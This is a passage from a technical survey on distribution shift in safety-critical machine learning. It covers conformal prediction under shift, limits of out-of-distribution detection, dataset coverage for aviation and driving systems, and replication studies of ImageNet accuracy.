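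The bound is far too loose to serve as a safety guarantee. If a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones with 51% accuracy, the bound rises by 2 percentage points, and at 60% accuracy it rises by 20. The sampling term is worse, because even for a tiny class of models with a VC dimension of 10, reducing it to one percentage point takes about 60 million unlabelled inputs from each setting. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best separating classifier is computationally intractable for most useful classes. A weaker classifier will underestimate the distance, so the computed figure may not be a valid bound.

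The bound is more useful as an explanation, because it separates a change in the inputs, which unlabelled data can reveal, from a change in the correct answers, which only labelled data can reveal. An engineer who can get 10,000 labelled cases from the new setting would do better to apply Hoeffding's inequality to those and ignore the old setting.

### Reweighting the old test

Fresh labels are often expensive. If engineers know how the inputs changed, they can reuse the old test by importance weighting. Each test case gets the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and

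$$R_Q = E_P[\,w(x)\, L(y, f(x))\,]$$

Suppose the detector's original test had 9,500 encounters in clear weather with 10 misses, and 500 in fog with 25 misses. For the coast, clear weather has a weight of 0.70/0.95, about 0.74, and fog has a weight of 0.30/0.05, or 6. The weighted count of misses is $10 \times 0.74 + 25 \times 6 \approx 157$ in 10,000 encounters, which gives the miss rate of 1.57% without new tests.

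Weighting the cases makes the estimate less precise, because almost all of it now rests on 25 misses in fog. A common rule of thumb calculates the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives about 4,300, less than half of the 10,000 cases tested. A worst-case guarantee loses even more precision. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows from 1.2 percentage points to 7.3, because a single miss can now count six times.

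Importance weighting also requires $p(y|x)$ to stay fixed, and it needs old data wherever the new inputs fall. It can't account for delivery robots, because the old data contains none. For images, engineers have to estimate the ratio, often from a classifier that separates old inputs from new, and an error in the ratio causes an error in the estimated failure rate.

### Prediction sets with a promised coverage

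All the bounds so far apply to a model that gives a single answer, which is either right or wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered, instead turns the model's answer into a set of answers with a guaranteed probability of containing the correct one.

Take a component that estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. The split version of the method works like this:

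1. Train the model and then leave it alone.
2. Run it on $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training, and record the size of each error.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and find the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. For each new image, report the model's estimate plus or minus that error.

With nine calibration cases, the errors might be 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.0 metres. For a miss rate of 20%, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 2.4 metres. If the model estimates 40 metres for a new image, the component reports 37.6 to 42.4 metres.

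This interval is guaranteed to contain the true distance with a probability of at least 80% if the ten cases, including the new image, are exchangeable. This means that reordering them would not change their joint probability, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. The error on the new image is unknown, but under exchangeability it is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is therefore among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and in that case it is no larger than 2.4 metres. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, but a bad model produces wide intervals.

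Even without shift, the method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases to give a finite interval, where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. With nine cases and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the interval depends on the tenth smallest of nine errors, which does not exist, so the only valid interval is infinite. A miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If fog makes up 5% of encounters, coverage of 92% in clear weather and 50% in fog averages about 90%, so overall coverage can be close to the target while coverage in fog is far below it. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, and Pournaderi notes that actual coverage falls below the target for about half of them. A developer who wants assurance about the particular set in use can raise the target by the Hoeffding margin. With 10,000 calibration cases,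 a target of 91.2% gives 95% confidence that actual coverage is at least 90%.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Shift breaks exchangeability because the new case comes from a different distribution than the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by giving each calibration error the importance weight of its input.

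Suppose the six smallest errors in the example came from daytime images and the three largest from night. Night made up a third of driving when the team collected the calibration data, and will make up two-thirds from now on. Night cases therefore get a weight of 2 and day cases 0.5. A new night image also gets a weight of 2, which the method assigns to an infinite error because the real error is unknown. The weights total 11. Added up from the smallest error, they reach 7/11 (64%) at 2.4 metres and 9/11 (82%) at 4.0 metres, so the margin for 80% coverage grows from 2.4 to 4.0 metres. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the margin grows when a shift favours difficult inputs and shrinks when it favours easy ones.

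Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and aimed for 90% coverage. The ordinary method achieved 90.2% on unshifted test data. When they resampled the test data to favour certain frequencies and airflow conditions, its coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8%, although results varied more from split to split because the effective sample was smaller. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves, whereas most operators would not know them.

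As in importance weighting, the relation between inputs and correct outputs must stay fixed, and the ratio must be known or accurately estimated. *KMM-CP* (2026) also states that the calibration distribution must cover every region that new inputs can come from. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a corresponding version for label shift, where the weights are ratios of label probabilities.

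Pournaderi's own results concern how much data the weighted method needs. Previous guarantees for a particular calibration set contained an unknown constant, so nobody could use them to certify anything, but the new ones are explicit. For $B = 4$, a permitted miss rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the simplest version needs 9,600 calibration cases, and a sharper version 1,100, before it can return anything narrower than the set of all possible answers.

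Pournaderi also showed that the largest ratio, $B$, can overstate how much the shift reduces the effective size of the calibration set. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old population and 1% of the new one, so $B$ is 21. A bound based on $B$ effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21. However, the average ratio over the most over-represented part of the new population, a part whose size equals the permitted miss rate, matters more. Over the top 5%, this average is only 5.2. The improvement depends on the over-represented group being rare. On the foggy coast, fog accounts for 30% of encounters, so the average over the top 5% is 6, the same as $B$, and using it gives no improvement.

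### Drift that nobody has measured

Often nobody knows the ratio at all, only that things change gradually. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and bound how far coverage can fall below the target:

$$\text{coverage gap} \le \frac{\sum_i w_i \, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

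$Z$ is the whole sequence of cases including the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. If the data are exchangeable, the distance is zero and using the weights does not reduce coverage. If the cases are independent, the distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases.

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 from each to the next. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by 10 percentage points. If each case instead gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, the bound allows a fall of 2 points. The weights then add up to the equivalent of only about 100 cases, so the intervals become less stable.

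Barber and colleagues also proved a tighter version of the guarantee that compares only the errors, not the full inputs, so drift in something the model ignores does not weaken it. On electricity data from Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for long stretches, while the coverage of the weighted method stayed close to it.

This approach makes no assumption about how the data change, but the strength of its guarantee depends on the total variation distances, which nobody can estimate. A developer who relies on it assumes that recent cases resemble the next one. That is reasonable for slow drift, such as a lens getting dirty, but not for sudden change, such as a car driving out of a tunnel into snow.

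Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed even this assumption by learning from mistakes during operation. They adjust the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next interval, while a success narrows it slightly. The step size $\gamma$ was 0.005 in their experiments. After $T$ predictions, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

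$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

For a target of 10%, this is $181/T$. After 10,000 predictions, the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%, even if an adversary chose the data.

This guarantee is very general, but it is weak over short periods. After 1,000 predictions, the miss rate can still differ from its target by 18 percentage points. With a target of 10%, the method could miss 23 times in a row before the interval became infinite and ended the run. If a car were measuring the distance to an obstacle, an entire accident could happen during those 23 misses. The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. Stock prices provide this, and Gibbs and Candès showed that the method coped with the 2008 financial crisis when predicting share price volatility. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may never receive the true value.

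Later work has focused on recovering faster after a shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proved bounds for shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift in advance. These bounds apply to coverage only if coverage varies smoothly with $\alpha_t$. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past predictions as new data arrive. In a simulation with a 90% target, its method covered 90.5% of values with intervals 2.9 units wide on average. Older methods using the same update rule covered 91% to 96%, with widths from 3.9 to 6.3, and adapted poorly after the shift. This improvement comes from synthetic data, and the newer method still depends on prompt feedback.

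### Why no detector can catch everything unfamiliar

None of these methods gives useful assurance about the first delivery robot, so many designs add a detector that rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A proof that the detector catches nearly all of them would reduce the share $\eta$ in the combined bound to the small fraction it misses, but several theorems show that no such proof can exist without further assumptions.

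This is difficult because the detector learns only from familiar inputs. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) connects this to the older problem of learning a concept from positive examples alone. It cites a 1987 remark by Natarajan that an arbitrary distribution can make any such learner err almost all the time.

*GradPCA* (2025) states that for any out-of-distribution (OOD) detector and any training distribution, some OOD distribution reduces the detector to random guessing. In a simple version of the argument, a finished detector must accept some inputs to be useful, but a new distribution could produce only inputs from the accepted region. The detector would accept them all, so if half of all inputs came from this new distribution, it would do no better than a coin toss.

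That leaves open whether a learning algorithm could succeed on a more reasonable range of problems. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers algorithms that receive examples from the familiar distribution and then, in use, face a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions. It defines detection as learnable for a range of such problems if, with more data, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of models can achieve, at a rate that holds for every problem in the range.

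Fang and colleagues first proved that, if the range includes all distributions, detection is not learnable for any class of models that can do more than give the same verdict every time. This is because inputs the detector should accept can overlap with inputs it should reject. A dark shape in fog could be a pedestrian, which the training data contain, or a deer, which they do not. The detector should accept the shape if deer are rare and reject it if they are common, but the training data do not show how common deer will be. The aircraft take-off component has the same problem with unusually warm air, because its only inputs are speed and altitude.

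Fang and colleagues showed that ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable if the model class meets three conditions: it has a finite VC dimension, it can reject any given input, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs its models can accept. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible values, so the finite case is of little practical help. Fang and colleagues obtained similar results for detectors scored on how well they rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

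*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened these results by dropping all limits on the class of models. Its no-free-lunch theorem applies to learners that must work with a number of examples fixed in advance, if arbitrarily large sets of inputs can be divided into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way and the probability can concentrate anywhere within the two regions.

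The proof is a counting argument. Take $3N$ inputs and choose $2N$ of them at random to be familiar, leaving $N$ unfamiliar. The learner sees at most $N$ examples, so at least half of the familiar inputs never appear in training. Nothing distinguishes these from the unfamiliar ones. If the learner rejects everything it has not seen, it wrongly rejects at least half of the familiar inputs. If it accepts everything, it misses all the unfamiliar ones. With a share $\pi$ of unfamiliar inputs in use, its expected error on some problem in the range is at least

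$$\min\left(\pi, \frac{1-\pi}{2}\right)$$

When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the worst-case error is 10%. A detector that accepts every input has the same error, so in the worst case a trained detector is no better than one that accepts everything.

A learner that can request more examples until it has enough does little better. Garov and Chaudhuri imagine familiar inputs spread evenly along a line. In a second version of the problem, the line has a tiny gap, and all unfamiliar inputs fall inside it. If the gap is small enough, the training examples will almost certainly look the same in both versions. Because the gap could be anywhere, a safe learner must be ready to reject inputs all along the line, including familiar ones. In at least one version of the problem, its error is at least $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. When that share is 10%, the error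 is at least 9%. The example also disproved an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

### Restrictions that make detection learnable

These results describe the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the distributions after seeing the algorithm. Data from real roads are not chosen this way, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data are better behaved. Experiments can measure how well detectors perform on particular test sets, but a proof must state the good behaviour as an assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri worked out which assumptions are enough.

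| Assumption | Learnable if the amount of data can depend on the problem? | Learnable with an amount of data fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two distributions has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
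| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar distribution also has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The positive results use simple algorithms. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, the detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. It will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will rarely reject a familiar one. If the familiar region is convex, the detector can accept everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training examples. This fails, for example, when most of the probability lies on the edge of a disc, because the shape touches the edge only at the training examples.

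The proof for separated inputs can require an enormous amount of data. It divides the familiar region into small cubes and requires enough examples to reach nearly all the cubes that matter. For two input dimensions, a region ten times as wide as $\tau$, an error of 1% and 99% confidence, this takes about 900,000 examples. With ten dimensions, the number of cubes alone is about $10^{18}$. A better algorithm might need fewer examples, but this proof can't be expected to cover raw camera images.

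Fang and colleagues found other conditions that make detection learnable. If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single model in the class comes close to the best result on the familiar inputs and on every possible kind of unfamiliar input at once. They also proved that a detector based on distances to nearby training examples succeeds when the familiar classes are themselves learnable, the unfamiliar inputs are well separated from the familiar ones, and the input space is closed and bounded.

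Engineers can sometimes defend assumptions like these for a component with a few measured inputs. Aircraft designers already specify ranges for speed and altitude, and the set of inputs within those ranges is convex. For a camera, a safety case would have to justify a minimum distance between every unfamiliar image and every familiar one, measured in pixels or in a network's internal features. Deer and pedestrians in thick fog can produce almost identical images, so engineers could not justify such a distance for those inputs.

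## Measuring datasets: what region do the data cover?

Many of the guarantees in the previous section hold only if the old data contain cases from every region that new inputs can come from. Engineers can partly check this by measuring the data, without running the model. If a component has only a few numeric inputs, they can also compute its operational design domain (ODD) from recordings instead of relying on experts to describe it.

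### A region built from recorded states

The simplest way to turn recordings into a region is to take their convex hull, the smallest shape without holes or dents that contains every recorded state. But the hull can include conditions that never occur in operation, such as physically impossible combinations of altitude and speed. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Johann Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center build a region that follows the data more closely.

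They first set some of the recorded states aside. Each remaining state $x_i$ becomes an anchor point, the centre of a kernel. This is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 further away. For a single measured quantity,

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma_i$ depends on how close the other anchor points are. Apart from a small lower limit,

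$$\sigma_i^2 \approx \ln N \cdot \tilde d^{\,2}\, e^{-d_i/\tilde d}$$

where $N$ is the number of anchor points, $d_i$ is the distance from this one to its nearest neighbour, and $\tilde d$ is the median of those distances. An anchor point with close neighbours gets a wide kernel that bridges the gaps between them. An isolated one gets a narrow kernel, because there is little evidence about the conditions around it.

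The kernels combine into a single score, the affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \alpha_i(x))$$

This has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, but the affinity is only a score. A state belongs to the region if its affinity reaches a threshold.

Suppose the data contain only two states, one with another aircraft 0 feet above and one with it 200 feet above. The width formula gives both kernels a width of about 100 feet. A height of 100 feet is one width from each anchor point, so each kernel contributes $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, and the affinity is $1 - 0.393^2 \approx 0.845$. A height of 300 feet is also one width from its nearest anchor point but three widths from the other, whose kernel contributes only 0.011, so the affinity is 0.611. With a threshold of 0.7, the region would include 100 feet but not 300.

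Engineers may also know of states that must stay outside the region, and they can set a maximum affinity for these. The algorithm finds the outside point with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats until every outside point is below the maximum. If 100 feet is an outside point in the example, the maximum is 0.1, and each step halves $\sigma_i^2$, then six steps reduce its affinity to 0.036. The affinity at 300 feet also falls, from 0.611 to 0.018, although nobody had ruled out that height. This side effect was much smaller in synthetic tests with 1,000 anchor points, where at most 5% of the valid points that had passed the threshold fell below it.

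The states set aside at the start determine the threshold. With 99 such states and a false-exclusion budget of 10%, the threshold is their tenth-lowest affinity. This is a form of conformal prediction, so if past and future states are exchangeable, the probability of wrongly excluding a future state is at most 10%. The budget does not limit how often the region wrongly includes a state.

An aircraft in steady flight may produce the same state thousands of times, and these repeated records would distort the kernel widths. The algorithm therefore merges them before it builds the kernels, but keeps every record in the set that determines the threshold, because the budget depends on how often each state occurs.

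### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified versions of ACAS X, a planned system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The vertical version advises pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal version advises them to turn left or right. The vertical version had 622,110 anchor points and the horizontal one 385,925. Published parameter ranges served as the known ODD. For the vertical version, these include a height difference of up to 3,000 feet in either direction and up to 40 seconds until the aircraft are closest. The researchers then generated a million test points for each version, half spread evenly over slightly enlarged ranges and half close to the anchor points.

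Precision, the share of accepted points that were inside the known ODD, was above 0.99 at every threshold. Accepting every point would have given a precision of 0.79 for the vertical version and 0.74 for the horizontal one. The high precision is unsurprising, however, because the anchor points came from within the ranges and the computed region stays close to them.

Recall, the share of points inside the known ODD that the method accepted, was much lower. With a false-exclusion budget of 10%, it was 0.592 for the vertical version and 0.461 for the horizontal one. Recall can be this low despite the budget because the budget weights each state by how often it occurs in the recordings. Half of the test points were drawn evenly from the whole range, and large parts of that range contained no recorded states.

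More records of the same kind would probably not have helped. At the lowest threshold, 5,000 randomly chosen anchor points gave the vertical version a recall of 0.63, the same as all 622,110. Someone would have to record different flights to fill the gaps, or show by other means that the empty areas are safe.

The known ODD was a simple box, so this test could not show how well the method handles holes. The researchers therefore created a hole by excluding the states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and no more than 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from the hole, and the kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%. The kernel method's rate fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied recorded states from the hole as outside points, which is possible only for a hazard that somebody has already identified and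 sampled.

The method works less well when there are many dimensions and few data. In a synthetic test with five dimensions and 1,000 anchor points, it accepted 86% of the points outside the true region when the threshold was fixed at 0.5. But with thresholds based on held-out data, it rejected at least 93.6% of outside points in three synthetic domains, including the five-dimensional one.

The main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the region shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. Recorded near misses can fall inside the region, while a safe manoeuvre that no pilot ever needed will fall outside it. They also did not test what happens when conditions change between development and operation, or when some recorded states are mislabelled.

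### A dataset that did not match its specification

Developers more often write the ODD first and produce data to match it. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) did this for runway detection, mostly with images from Google Earth. They defined a landing cone using the six ranges described earlier for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. To generate viewpoints, they added Gaussian noise to the centre of each range. They then plotted the aircraft's positions in three dimensions and concluded that the training images spanned the whole cone. Cappi and colleagues later used the same kind of plot to judge whether the dataset was complete.

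Dario and colleagues instead checked the images one by one against the six ranges. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (about 64%) were inside the cone. They could not check the weather or lighting because the dataset does not record them.

The plots had not revealed this because they showed a different kind of coverage. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from research on automated driving: how much of the ODD the recordings cover, and how much of the recorded data falls into the defined scenario categories. The plots showed that there were images throughout the cone, but not how many were outside it. They also left out roll, pitch and yaw, so an image could appear to be in the cone even if its attitude was outside the permitted range.

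Gaussian noise may explain much of the mismatch, because it has no upper limit. If each of six parameters independently stays within its range in 93% of images, all six do so in only 65%, so about a third of the images fall outside the ODD even though each parameter looks nearly right on its own.

The test images had the same problem. When Dario and colleagues used the cone check as a runtime monitor, it rejected about a fifth of them. The effect on the measured error rate was small in this case. Their detector made errors on 20.2% of all test images, and their results imply 19.6% for those inside the cone. But nobody could have known this without checking the images. A safety case should therefore not treat a dataset's published ODD as a description of its contents. Checking takes little effort when every image comes with the aircraft's position and attitude.

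*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the original sampling produced unrealistic landings. The new version draws each parameter evenly from its range, but viewpoints near the border can still fall outside, because a runway's position can differ by a few metres between Google Earth and a flight simulator, and changing an aircraft's roll and pitch can also change its yaw. The dataset therefore labels each runway by whether the aircraft is inside that runway's cone, and adds an "Extended ODD" label for cases just beyond the limits.

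Viewpoints sampled evenly cover the whole cone, but real aircraft probably spend most of their approaches near its centre. Cappi and colleagues define a dataset as representative only if each parameter also has the specified distribution. An error rate measured on evenly sampled viewpoints would need reweighting to estimate the error rate in real landings.

### Which combinations of conditions occur

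A dataset can cover every condition separately and still lack important combinations. Combinatorial coverage measures this. Engineers divide each factor, such as weather, into a few values and count how many combinations of $t$ values appear in the data:

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

$D^t$ is the set of combinations that occur in dataset $D$, and $U^t$ is the set of all valid combinations. If $U^t$ includes impossible combinations, the dataset can never reach full coverage, so someone has to remove them.

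The earlier example has five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four types of road. Five images can include every value at least once. There are 47 pairs of values from different factors, such as rain at night or fog on a motorway, and each image contains three pairs, so five images cover at most 15 of them. Twenty well-chosen images can cover all 47 pairs, but they contain only 20 of the 60 possible combinations of all three factors.

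Dividing the six landing parameters into ten bands each gives a million full combinations but only 1,500 pairs of bands, so counting pairs is far more manageable. Counting pairs is a reasonable compromise if most failures need only two unusual conditions, such as low sun and a wet road, but it would not reveal a failure that needs three. The result also depends on how engineers choose the bands. If "fog" is a single value, one image of thin mist also counts as covering dense fog.

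Another approach is to divide the ODD into smaller parts, called "micro-ODDs", and argue that each one is complete. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* discusses one such proposal, which does not specify how small the parts should be. The proposal also relies on sampling, which covers the domain only on average, whereas the European aviation regulator's wording implies that coverage must be exhaustive.

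*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses a related measure to compare two datasets. If $D_S$ is the training data and $D_T$ comes from testing or operation, the measure is the share of combinations in $D_T$ that never appear in $D_S$:

$$SDCC^t(D_T, D_S) = \frac{|D_T^t \setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|}$$

If a month of driving includes 40 pairs and four of them are missing from the training data, the result is 10%. Engineers can then list the four pairs and collect images of them.

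Some evidence suggests that coverage is useful. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model. But adding data usually increases both coverage and size, so it can be hard to tell which caused an improvement.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, used coverage to improve the test sets for two systems that recognise stop signs and railway tracks in images, respectively. They looked for missing combinations, added test images, and then applied other techniques such as adding noise. Both systems scored worse on the enlarged test sets, and Sahu and Carlan took this as a sign that the new images had exposed weaknesses. The process is a good way to find defects, but the lower scores do not estimate the failure rate in use, because the process favours images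 that make the model fail. Some suggested combinations may also hardly ever occur, such as their own example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

Combinatorial coverage also ignores how often each combination occurs. If the pedestrian detector's original data included fog in every relevant combination, comparing them with data from the foggy coast would give a result of zero, even though the detector misses far more pedestrians there. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* makes a similar criticism of ontologies, which are structured lists of the things a system may encounter and their properties. It proposes adding probabilities so that engineers can compare the proportions in a dataset with those in the specification.

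### Testing whether two datasets differ

Engineers can also compare the proportions in two datasets directly. Cappi and colleagues plotted histograms of image properties in LARD, such as how much of each picture the runway takes up, and found them similar for the training and test sets. This similarity is weak evidence about real landings, because the same generator produced nearly all the images in both sets. In the few real images, the runway tended to be slightly further towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit.

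A two-sample test replaces this visual comparison with a calculation. It gives the probability, called the p-value, of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both datasets came from the same distribution. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. For a single quantity such as brightness, engineers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the share of images below each brightness level in the two datasets and takes the largest difference.

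Images contain too many pixels for this to work well directly. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to compress images before testing them. The best method overall was to run an already trained classifier on both datasets and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of its outputs. Ten outputs require ten tests, so the p-value threshold for each test is 0.5%, which keeps the overall false alarm rate under 5%.

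They also tested MNIST's standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers normally treat as samples from the same distribution, and found a significant difference between them. The difference seemed to come from how people had written the digit 6, and it did not harm the classifier.

With large datasets, statistical tests often detect differences that barely affect performance. Suppose 30% of 100,000 old images and 31% of 100,000 new ones show night scenes. The p-value is about one in a million, so the difference is almost certainly real. But if the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 0.2% at night, its overall miss rate rises only from 0.130% to 0.131%.

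The opposite mistake, missing a change that matters, is more dangerous. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians, and then one in every 1,000 encounters starts to involve a person on a new kind of scooter that the detector always misses. Its miss rate roughly doubles. A sample of 1,000 new encounters has a 37% chance of containing no scooters at all. Even if engineers knew to count scooters, they would need six in the new sample, compared with none in an old sample of the same size, for a statistically significant difference. Finding six would take about 6,000 encounters on average. If the engineers tested only brightness, they might never detect the change, however many images they collected.

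Testing the classifier's outputs has a similar weakness. If a detector gives the same output for a backlit pedestrian as for an empty road, the test cannot distinguish an increase in backlit pedestrians from an increase in empty roads. Also, no test on inputs alone can detect concept shift.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* criticises an earlier aviation study for using one significance test on one simple feature to judge whether data were representative. It argues that certification needs a process that covers both representativeness and completeness.

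For a safety case, it is more useful to ask whether a difference is small enough to tolerate. For the pedestrian detector, the tolerable share of fog was about 18% of encounters. Suppose an operator samples 1,000 independent encounters and finds that 120 were in fog. The increase from the original 5% is highly statistically significant, but the operator can be 95% confident that the true share is below 14%. The detector therefore still meets its requirement if the fog is no harder to see through than the fog in the original test.

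## Experiments on how models perform when inputs change

Measuring a dataset can show that the inputs have changed, but not how the change affects the model's performance. To measure that effect, researchers keep the model fixed, change the inputs in a known way and compare the errors. If nothing else differs, the change in inputs must have caused the change in errors. In the formula for the overall failure rate, such an experiment estimates $r(s)$, the failure rate in one situation, such as the 5% of pedestrians missed in fog. It does not estimate $P(s)$, the share of encounters that happen in that situation, or the failure rate in conditions that nobody thought to test.

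### A test set collected twice

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports one of the best-known experiments. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid crowdworkers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its error rate rose by more than half.

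Recht and colleagues concluded that models were less accurate on the new test images because those images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. They thought overfitting was an unlikely cause, even though developers had been tuning models on the original test images for years. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, whereas overfitting should have produced diminishing returns.

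Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how the replication matched images by selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agree that an image shows its labelled class. Each frequency came from a limited number of workers, so some poor images scored well by luck, and the new images were harder than their scores suggested. After this correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

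The shift was therefore mostly an unintended result of filtering. This offers little reassurance for a safety case, because a careful team tried to reproduce a distribution and still ended up with a much higher error rate. A developer who collects "the same kind of data" for a new city will probably have less control over the process.

Scores on the original test have since risen. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3%, a record for linear probing, in which developers freeze a trained network and fit only a simple final layer. If the 2019 trend still held, a model with that result would score about 79% on the new images.

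### Accuracy before and after a shift

The stable ranking turned out to be common. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 models under 213 test conditions. On four datasets of unmodified images collected in a different way from ImageNet, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy after the shift, with $r^2$ between 0.83 and 1.00. (An $r^2$ of 1 means that the points lie exactly on the fitted line.)

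This makes it easy to mistake a generally better model for one that copes better with change. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies before and after the shift, and $\beta$ is the accuracy after the shift that the trend predicts. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a model with 80% on the old images should get 68.6% on the new ones. A model that gets 70% has an effective robustness of 1.4 points.

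Most techniques intended to improve robustness did not improve it on natural shifts. The main exception was training on far more data, but even this helped little. One model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the trend, but another, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below it. The trend did not hold on ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because one particular model had misclassified them. Models weaker than that one did barely better than chance, while accuracy rose steeply among the stronger ones.

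A reliable trend helps a developer choose between models, but it doesn't give the failure rate in a new setting. Fitting the trend line requires labelled data from that setting, and a developer who has that data can measure the failure rate directly.

WILDS, a benchmark from 2020, tests how models perform under changes that happen in practice. One task trains models to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and tests them on slides from another. A second trains models to recognise animals in photographs from some wildlife cameras and tests them on photographs from cameras elsewhere. Several things change at once in these tasks, including the equipment and the mix of cases, so it is hard to attribute a drop in accuracy to any one of them.

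Natural shifts in weather, surroundings or object appearance still often make object detectors perform worse, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer and Fokkinga, 2026). The paper also found little research on making detectors specifically more robust, even though a detector has to locate an object as well as name it.

### Do artificial corruptions predict natural ones?

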